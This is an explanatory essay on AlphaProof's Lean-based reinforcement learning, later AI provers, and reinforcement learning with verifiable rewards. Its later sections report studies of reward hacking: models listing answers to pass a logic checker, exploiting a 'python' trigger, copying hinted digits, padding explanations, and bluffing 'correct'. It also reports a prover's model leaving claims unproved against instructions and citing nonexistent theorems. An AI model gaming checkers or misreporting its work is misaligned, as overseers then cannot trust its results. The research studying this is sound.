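AlphaProof practiced on about 80 million formal statements, and nobody checked whether most of them matched the problems they came from. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), who describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, count every statement as useful practice, because even a mistranslated statement is true or false, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. A translation needs to be faithful when somebody wants a particular problem solved, but training required only a supply of statements and Lean's verdicts.

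### Proof search as a one-player game

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position is a proof state (the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available), and a move is a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns a new state or an error. An attempt starts from a statement and ends when Lean has a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

In AlphaProof, as in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search. The 3-billion-parameter network takes the proof state as text, generates tactics to try, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

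The reward is −1 for every tactic, like the penalty for each step in Sutton and Barto's maze, so a shorter proof has a higher total. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the total counts only the longest branch. For example, the Lean proof of "q and p" from "p and q" uses one tactic to split the goal and one more to prove each half. Its total is −2 because each branch consists of the split and one other tactic.

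This rule favors even splits. If a proof's first tactic splits the goal into two branches of five tactics each, the total is −6. If the branches have one and nine tactics, the total is −10, although both proofs contain eleven tactics. Hubert and colleagues welcome this effect, which adds a little guidance about method to a reward that otherwise favors only short proofs.

Splits also change the search. A chess player needs only one good move in each position, but a proof is complete only when every branch is. AlphaProof's search converts the estimated number of remaining tactics, n, into a score:

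Q = 0.99^(n − 1)

Suppose n is 10 for one option and 30 for another, which gives scores of about 0.91 and 0.75. If the options are two tactics for the same goal, the search ranks the first higher because it seems to lead to a shorter proof. If they are two goals that both need proofs, the search uses 1 minus the score, which gives 0.09 and 0.25, so it ranks the second, seemingly harder goal higher. Starting with the harder goal makes sense because work on the easy one is wasted if the hard one is impossible. In both cases the search adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried, as AlphaZero's does.

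Lean has no list of legal moves, since a tactic can be any string of text. The network therefore proposes six tactics at a time, and the search samples more in states that it visits often. The search discards tactics that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. AlphaProof has no opponent, so unlike AlphaZero it never has to commit to a move. It keeps a single search tree until it finds a whole proof or runs out of budget.

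### What the network learns from a verdict

When a search finds a proof, AlphaProof stores each state along the proof with the tactic it used there. Training makes the network more likely to write those tactics in those states and corrects its estimates of how many tactics remained. AlphaProof learns nothing from failed attempts, so Lean's verdict determines which attempts become training examples. AlphaZero, by contrast, learns from every finished game, because when one side loses, the other wins.

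Attempts to prove a false statement are wasted, so a scheduling program called the matchmaker assigns half of AlphaProof's attempts to disproving. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, so Lean checks it in the same way. About half of the attempts at any undecided statement still have no chance of success, but this way AlphaProof can learn from false statements too.

The matchmaker also controls difficulty, using weights that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplementary tables:

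| AlphaProof's record on a statement | Weight in the choice of the next task |
|---|---|
| Few attempts so far, or success only some of the time | 1 |
| Still undecided after eight attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved in twelve attempts in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The matchmaker weights undecided statements over mastered ones by 100 to 1, whereas the formula p(1 − p) treats hopeless and mastered tasks alike. This weighting is sensible when the learner is improving, since a statement it can't prove today may be provable next week. The matchmaker also allows more search after failures, from 250 simulations up to 16,000.

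### What people supplied

AlphaZero received the rules of a game and little else besides its search and network design. AlphaProof received much more:

| Input | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The rules for winning | Lean's acceptance of a proof or disproof |
| Practice environment | A simulator of the game | Lean and its library Mathlib, plus about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics |
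| General text | None | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics |
| Examples of expert play | None | 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib |
| Starting positions | One per game | About 1 million human problems, translated into 80 million statements, plus 3,500 that people translated |
| Help with translation | None needed | 2,500 problems translated by experts, which are also among the 3,500 |
| Control of difficulty | An equal opponent, through self-play | The matchmaker's rules |
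| Help with hard cases | None | 791 examples of how to vary a problem |

The general text and the Mathlib steps contain a lot of human method. In the first stage of training, the network went through the text about 50 times and learned to predict missing pieces of it. In the second, it learned to imitate the Mathlib steps, each of which pairs a proof state with the tactic that a person used next. This imitation continued throughout reinforcement learning, with 10% of the training examples still coming from Mathlib. Across a million updates with 4,096 examples each, every human proof step would appear about 1,400 times on average.

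The practice environment also contains human methods. One of AlphaProof's published proofs uses only two tactics to solve a problem from the 2020 Olympiad, an inequality about four positive numbers that add up to 1. The first tactic applies Mathlib's theorem about weighted averages of four numbers. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for proving inequalities, and gives it five hints. AlphaProof found the right theorem and hints, but people had already proved the theorem and programmed `nlinarith`.

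AlphaProof is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a success criterion is enough. It supports the claim that a system that starts with a competent policy can improve far beyond the people it imitated, or at least beyond their recorded proofs, when a checker judges its attempts. Hubert and colleagues report no run that started without human proofs, so it is unknown how much of the result depends on those proofs.

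### Why mathematics could not start from zero

Random play was enough to get AlphaZero started, but it is much less productive in Lean. Mathlib has a five-letter tactic, `tauto`, that proves simple logical facts such as "q and p" from "p and q" in one step. A program that typed five random lowercase letters would produce it about once in 12 million tries. Most theorems need longer proofs, and each further tactic multiplies the odds against finding one at random. A learner that trained only on its successes would have almost no data, so AlphaProof began by imitating people.

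Provers need human-written problems for a different reason. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no single starting position, as chess does, from which a prover could reach everything else through self-play. It also has no opponent to set the difficulty, so somebody has to supply many statements, including enough that the prover can solve.

People have written millions of problems in ordinary language but few in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained its language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the problems into Lean. Experts first translated 2,500 problems by hand and wrote detailed explanations for about 50 of them. The model then wrote explanations for others, which brought the number of training examples to about 7,000.

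To get more training examples, the team had the model translate problems that experts had already translated. A version of AlphaProof with little computing power then tried to prove the two translations equivalent, and each success was added to the training set. The final set had about 70,000 examples. This test can accept a translation with the wrong meaning, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. A prover strong enough to prove both translations can therefore prove them equivalent even if they mean different things. Limiting AlphaProof's computing power makes this less likely, since many of the problems are then too hard to prove outright.

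The finished translator correctly translated 60% of 50 Olympiad problems on the first try. Google DeepMind made about 80 translations of each problem on average, so that at least one was likely to be correct. Producing these translations, a step equivalent to setting up the board in chess, took about 100,000 TPU-days of computing, more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's reinforcement learning.

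### Training on variants of one problem

When search alone doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof continues learning after receiving it. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It gives the network something to learn from when every attempt at the problem itself fails.

Gemini first writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, analogous problems and possible intermediate steps. Its instructions include examples from the set of 791 problem-variant pairs, which illustrate strategies that mathematicians recommend. A simpler program adds variants by systematically changing hypotheses and goals. Promising variants then serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. This process produces hundreds of thousands of statements related to the original.

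A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual training loop on these variants and the original problem. At first it can prove only some of the easier variants. Each proof adjusts the network slightly toward arguments that work in this area, so it can then prove more variants and sometimes the original. Training on a problem stops as soon as AlphaProof proves it.

The variants do not need to be translated faithfully, because AlphaProof only has to learn from them. But the choice of variants reflects human advice about how to approach a hard problem. People kept such advice out of AlphaProof's reward, but it still influences which tasks AlphaProof learns from.

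### Results by subject and computing power

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, all of which people had written in Lean. They excluded purely geometric Olympiad problems because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary geometry. Their supplementary tables give these success rates, with average computing per problem:

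| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Variants, 50 TPU-days | Variants, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
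| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

Training on variants did worse than a long search only in geometry, but that subject has just 20 problems, so each one changes the score by five percentage points.

Across all the Olympiad problems, a long search solved 43.7% and the longest training on variants solved 58.3%. That training took 500 TPU-days per problem, or 129,000 TPU-days for all 258 problems, which is more than AlphaProof's entire main training. The main training had already made search far more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, and earlier versions could not match this even with much more search.

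Combinatorics results are far worse. More computing improved them, but even the result in the last column is below the first for algebra. One possible reason is that AlphaProof had few realistic combinatorics problems to learn from, since the translator was right on only 33.3% of combinatorics problems in its Olympiad test, compared with 81.3% of algebra problems. AlphaProof can still practice on a wrong translation, but it may learn a different skill. Combinatorics problems may also be harder to state and prove in Lean. Hubert and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

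### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two in algebra and one in number theory. The team stopped AlphaProof's general training and fixed its settings before the organizers released the problems. AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of these three. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

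Experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Their first attempts at one combinatorics problem failed, and translating it took more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated exactly the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Some of the problems also ask contestants to find all numbers or functions with a certain property, and Lean can check such an answer only once somebody has proposed it. Gemini therefore generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in ten-minute searches. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one of the problems it later solved, 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all three proofs full marks.

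### Gold medals without Lean

A year later, language models reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose. According to a summary in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, OpenAI's model had trained on many kinds of tasks rather than mainly for the Olympiad. It used neither Lean nor any other tool, and had about as much time as the students.

Google DeepMind also changed its approach. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread started by AlphaProof developer Wieser (2025), a participant observed that the company had apparently used Gemini directly that year, without Lean as a checker. He asked whether AlphaProof's approach was inferior to a general model, but the thread contains no answer.

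The 2025 results show that a strong model doesn't need a proof checker while it works on competition problems. They provide little evidence about what it needs during training, because neither company has published its full training method. The model's ability to check its own work may mean that it had a better algorithm or a less sparse reward than earlier models, but this is speculation from the summary in the forum.

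Without Lean, people have to check the proofs. When OpenAI published prose solutions to ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, it noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round of the same challenge, held in October 2026, in which 30 experts judged five AI systems on ten new problems. The best system passed on nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on seven and the weakest on none. Proofs with small, easily corrected errors could still pass. Even strong systems therefore submit some wrong proofs, and experts are needed to identify them.

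### A language model and a loop

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's next prover, AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a general model with Lean. In its simplest version, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly edits a Lean file that contains the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. Lean checks the file after each edit and returns any error message to the model. If a session ends without a complete proof, the model leaves notes for the next one.

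The full version can also send parts of a proof to AlphaProof. It adds a collection of unfinished proofs, from which it picks promising ones to develop. Lean's verdict doesn't distinguish between unfinished proofs, so the team had another language model compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and turned the comparisons into Elo ratings. These ratings guide the search, which succeeds only if Lean accepts a finished proof.

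The full version settled 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems then in Google DeepMind's collection, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A model had translated these conjectures, so the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence.

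One of the solved problems, number 125, concerns the same kind of sums as Problem 124, with bases 3 and 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N for all large N. The system proved that they do not. It had first proved a result for a different meaning of "share", which exposed an ambiguity in the original question.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler versions on the nine solved problems. To their surprise, the plain loop solved all nine. AlphaProof alone and the loop with smaller language models both solved none. The full version cost two to five times less than the plain loop on two of the problems and about twice as much on most of the others.

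This comparison favors the full version in one respect, because it covers only the nine problems that version had already solved. Nobody ran the plain loop on the other 344, where it might have solved some that the full version missed. But the plain loop also had advantages, since it got 100 attempts at each problem and the problems were already known to be solvable. The smaller models' failure is more informative, because they received the same error messages from Lean. The loop therefore works only with a model that is already good at mathematics.

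The failed attempts suggest that Lean still made a difference. In many of them, the model moved the whole difficulty into one intermediate claim and left it unproved, even after the team told it not to. In others, it relied on nonexistent theorems that it described as well known. A reader could easily miss either gap in a prose proof, but both show up as placeholders in a Lean file.

### Certificates after the fact

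In 2026, OpenAI usually produced the Lean version of a proof last. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for a group of results from August, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. For the Navier–Stokes proof in September, according to Jiang and colleagues, about 10,000 AI agents searched for 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

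The proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed the same order. A model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof on October 26. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus at a typical moment. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

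Long proofs that mathematicians already accept have also become quicker to formalize. Jiang and colleagues report that a team of Claude agents, with occasional guidance from people, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

A certificate that takes a day can catch errors in a result before anyone builds on it, but many of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October have none. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three papers because they shared a sign error that invalidated one of their constructions. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error.

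Even papers with Lean code may have only partial certificates. For one group of OpenAI's results, on the volumes of convex shapes, the Lean proofs cover several of the geometric bounds but not the related inequalities about functions in the same papers. A certificate can also stop working when Lean changes. One of AlphaProof's published proofs failed when a reader copied it into a newer version of Lean, because one of the tactics had changed. The proof was still valid in the version AlphaProof had used.

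A certificate also doesn't help readers understand a proof. The computer scientist Henry Yuen studied one of the August results, about games in quantum computing. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he complains that the main idea is hard to find in the paper presenting the result, and that the existence of a Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

### Training signal or certificate?

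For specialized provers, Lean's verdict is still a training signal. Jiang and colleagues list several that use it as a reward, including DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. One recent method uses more than a single verdict per proof. It rewards each tactic that Lean accepts and marks the first one that fails. This is a process reward, but it doesn't require human judgment about what counts as progress. It is limited, though, because a tactic can be valid without helping to complete the proof.

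In the systems behind the best-known results of 2026, Lean's publicly known role is to check the model's work. In AlphaProof Nexus, the model uses Lean's feedback to correct its work as it goes, while in OpenAI's proofs, Lean confirms an argument the model has already found. It is not public whether Lean's verdicts also helped train these models. They could have, since a model that can translate its own prose proofs into Lean within a day can also be rewarded when those translations pass the check.

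AlphaProof is still better evidence for the argument about success criteria than later systems, even though they have solved much harder problems, because its developers have published what people supplied and how Lean's verdicts changed the network. The later proofs show that AI can find deep mathematics and that Lean can confirm it, but not how much of the ability came from a stated goal and how much from human mathematics in the training data.

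## Rewarding language models for verifiable answers

Few questions have a formal statement in Lean, but many have a known final answer, and programming exercises often come with tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts these problems, a program checks its answers, and the result is used as the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit DeepSeek's R1 model with making the method popular.

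### One update, worked out

GRPO, the usual training method, turns the reward r of each answer i, which is 1 or 0, into an advantage over the other answers in its group:

A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one answer passes, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal.

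Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes mistaken steps more likely when the answer passes and good steps less likely when it fails. AlphaZero had more precise guidance because its search produced a target for every move. PPO, an older method for language models, trains a second network to predict partway through an answer how it will turn out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that DeepSeek preferred not to use a second network because it is usually about as large as the model itself and its predictions are unreliable when the model may later revise what it has written.

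GRPO also uses clipping to restrict how much an update can change the probability of a piece of text, and a penalty to discourage the model from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers usually train a language model to imitate worked answers before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It took a model that had only been pre-trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing about 5.3 million answers in total.

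R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Its answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait" and "mistake", which often accompany rechecking of earlier steps, became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had rewarded rechecking. Memorized test questions probably don't explain the result, because the model also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the base model's training data ended.

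R1-Zero is the purest well-documented case of a language model learning to reason from outcome rewards, but its starting point was nothing like AlphaZero's random network. From pre-training it inherited:

- the contents of 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages, e-books and other text, including a great deal of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out
- some answers by OpenAI's models, which were on the web pages DeepSeek had collected (DeepSeek says it didn't add them deliberately)
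- enough skill to get 15.6% of AIME answers right before any reward.

Because of the last item, the learner sometimes succeeded from the start. If R1-Zero had a 15.6% chance of answering each question correctly, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers would contain no correct one. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar explanation, in which pre-training lets the model produce plausible candidates and reinforcement learning picks out the good ones.

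DeepSeek also gave the model a little guidance on method. It prompted the model to reason before answering, and it used a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for putting the reasoning between special markers.

The reward did not measure readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek added examples that people had edited, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models that scored helpfulness and safety. The language reward slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable answers.

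### What a pass proves

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to tell whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct. It used questions with short final answers and programming tasks with tests. These are easier to check, but a correct answer or a passed test establishes less than a correct proof.

| Checker | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
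|---|---|---|
| Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement says what people meant |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the expected one | Whether the reasoning was valid |
| Software tests | The program gave the right results on the tested inputs | Whether it works on other inputs |

Lean's check gives the strongest guarantee of correctness, provided its kernel is sound. When the reward depends on matching an answer key, a model can earn it by guessing. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so random guesses would earn the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

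Numerical answers are harder to guess. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that their models rarely got right. Their RLVR-trained model had solved 25 such grade-school problems, and for 23 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The same was true for four of six AIME problems. This criterion is lenient, because a problem counts even if its other correct answers rested on bad reasoning. Those answers would still have earned the full reward in training.

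Answer checkers often reject correct final answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones. A program that compares text may mark 0.5 wrong when the reference answer is 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

Software tests tend to fail in the other direction, by passing incorrect code. For example, a function that should return the nth term of an arithmetic sequence, a + (n − 1)d, might mistakenly use n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the correct program returns 9 and the buggy one returns 7, so a test with these values catches the error. But if every test uses d = 0, both programs return a and pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a training program that runs only a visible set of tests can reward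 code that doesn't do its job. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an automated attacker looked for faulty patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

Tests can also be slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long.

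### Paying for a claim that no test can confirm

The sequence example comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which trained models to judge whether programs are correct. A model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because passing some of them doesn't prove that a program works on every input. To imitate bugs that tests miss, the paper gave a reward of b for every "correct" answer, without checking it, and a reward of r for a working counterexample.

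Suppose the program is buggy and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. An honest attempt earns r if the counterexample works, or pr on average, while a bluff always earns b. The honest attempt therefore earns more on average only if pr > b. One coding model started with p = 0.735, so it would earn more by bluffing if the two rewards were equal. To prevent that, r would have to be more than about 1.36 times b.

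No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing, but rewarding honesty too much caused a different error. At pr/b = 3, two models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. The right reward therefore depends on the model's skill, so the designer has to know more than the success criterion.

### When false rewards outnumber true ones

The harm from false acceptances also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it gives these rewards:

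| Attempts that are right | True rewards | False rewards | False share of all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 1% | 10 | about 20 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 20 | 95% |

The checker does little harm on easy tasks, but most of the rewards it gives on hard tasks are false, so a small test on easy questions could miss the problem.

A model can still learn when most rewards are false, provided the errors are random. In this example, a correct answer always receives a reward of 1, while a wrong one receives 0.02 on average. The 20 false rewards go to unrelated wrong answers, so they push the model in different directions. More generally, if a checker randomly accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of right ones, the average reward for right answers is higher by 1 − f − g. Learning should continue as long as this difference is positive.

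In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, leaving a difference of only 0.2 between the rates at which correct and incorrect answers were accepted. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no verdicts were reversed. When half the verdicts were reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the formula is only a rough guide.

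Errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. If all 20 false rewards go to answers that use the same trick, the model soon uses that trick more often. In a controlled test on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

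*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a conflict in the literature over whether RLVR tolerates false acceptances or amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the conflict disappears once random errors are separated from those a model can exploit.

### A rule or a list

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a trick that models use on a logic benchmark. Each task describes some trains, including which ones travel east. The model must find a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The original checker only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each of those trains, so a model can pass by listing their directions: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on.

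To detect this, Helff and colleagues check each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A real rule still works, because the red car is still red, but a list that mentions train 0 fails when no train has that name. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second.

On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 took one shortcut and GPT-5 nano took 184. GPT-5 mini took 59 at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest, so more reasoning gave it more opportunities to find the shortcut. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

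Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because no model trained without it took any. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed how it trained these GPT-5 models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, which weakens the comparison. A newer OLMo version with longer RLVR training took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the renaming check. With the original checker, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renaming score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run with each checker, but the runs differed in nothing else.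 The instructions had always asked for a general rule, so the stricter checker enforced more of what the instructions said.

### Why the training log cannot reveal the error

Helff and colleagues could measure the shortcuts because they had a second check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training log alone is not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Training uses only the checker's verdict, so it would proceed identically in two cases with the same questions, model and checker, even if every accepted answer were correct in one case and some were wrong in the other. Both cases would produce the same logs, however detailed, so no program that relies only on those logs can tell the cases apart.

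Reward can also rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 70%. The reward has risen by a third, but the proportion of correct answers has fallen from 30% to 24%.

Moya and colleagues produced this effect in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and the wrong ones before them, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but 2.2% were correct.

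The researchers had taught the model this trick before reinforcement learning by training it on a mixture of examples in which 30% used it, so the experiment shows how RLVR spreads an existing behavior. In simpler simulations, the result depended on how common the behavior was at the start. Accuracy improved along with reward when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at first, but fell throughout when half were.

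Some outside information about correctness is enough to fix the problem. Moya and colleagues checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct and used the results to correct each update. Accuracy reached 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they got by checking every accepted answer.

### Seven faulty checkers and one exact one

We usually can't measure exactly how much harm a faulty checker does without a perfect one for comparison. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a perfect checker can be built. Models explain the decisions of a program that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can go through them all and determine exactly which features were responsible for each decision.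 An explanation's true score is at most 1 and falls if it omits a relevant feature or includes an irrelevant one.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score as the reward, then repeated the training with seven types of faulty checker. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a separate run.

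| What the reward measured | True score after training | Steps that taught nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
| How many relevant features the explanation cited, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 | 75 |
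| The exact score, after random errors in reading 15% of the features | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 and 0 |
| The exact score for an outdated program that lacked one rule | 0.875 and 0.840 | 16 and 4 |

The reward for naming the right decision is an ordinary outcome reward. It taught the model almost nothing because the model nearly always named the right decision, so every answer passed in almost every group. People wanted accurate reasons, but this checker tested only the decision.

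With the reward for citing enough features, by contrast, the model kept learning, but it learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, it cited eight features when three had determined the decision. In one run, the faulty checker's score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score had dropped to 0.667.

The outdated program got some decisions wrong but did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations in the right order. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so scoring every answer too low by the same amount does not affect learning.

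Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these results before training by measuring how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The outcome checker did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

In ten further runs with different software and models, the reward that encouraged padding always lowered the true score compared with exact training, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. Several attempts to explain the smaller drops failed.

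### Does RLVR teach anything new?

Even with an accurate checker, an improvement after RLVR may come mostly from abilities the model already had. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on its training problems, all from competition mathematics:

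| | One attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in repeated attempts, while its base model solved the same 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual problems, with few exceptions, and concluded that RLVR makes good answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

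They attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. Random text, like random tactics in Lean, would almost never earn a reward. Pre-training solves that problem by making sensible answers likely, but it also makes unfamiliar approaches hard to learn because the model is unlikely to try them and can't learn from answers it never writes.

Pass@256 makes the benefit of RLVR look small. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem succeeds at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time, so it scores almost as well as a model with a 50% chance. Someone without a checker to pick out a correct answer would notice a big difference between the two. The experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could surpass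 its base model.

AlphaProof's results suggest the opposite, since earlier versions of its network couldn't match the final one even with much more search. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR can also take language models beyond the abilities of their base models if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore depend on the choice of tasks and the length of training.

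### Random rewards

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized in mathematics, improves substantially even when the rewards are random or favor wrong answers. Random rewards favor no answer on average, so the improvement must come from something besides the checker.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested three such rewards: one given by coin toss, one given only for wrong answers, and one given for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. It attributes the results to data contamination, meaning the model had already seen test material in earlier training. If so, almost any further training might help the model recall the answers.

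*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers clipping as another explanation for the effect of random rewards. With clipping, random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are, without teaching it which answers are right. The paper's experiments used training problems that are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the test problems could still be contaminated, so both explanations could be partly true.

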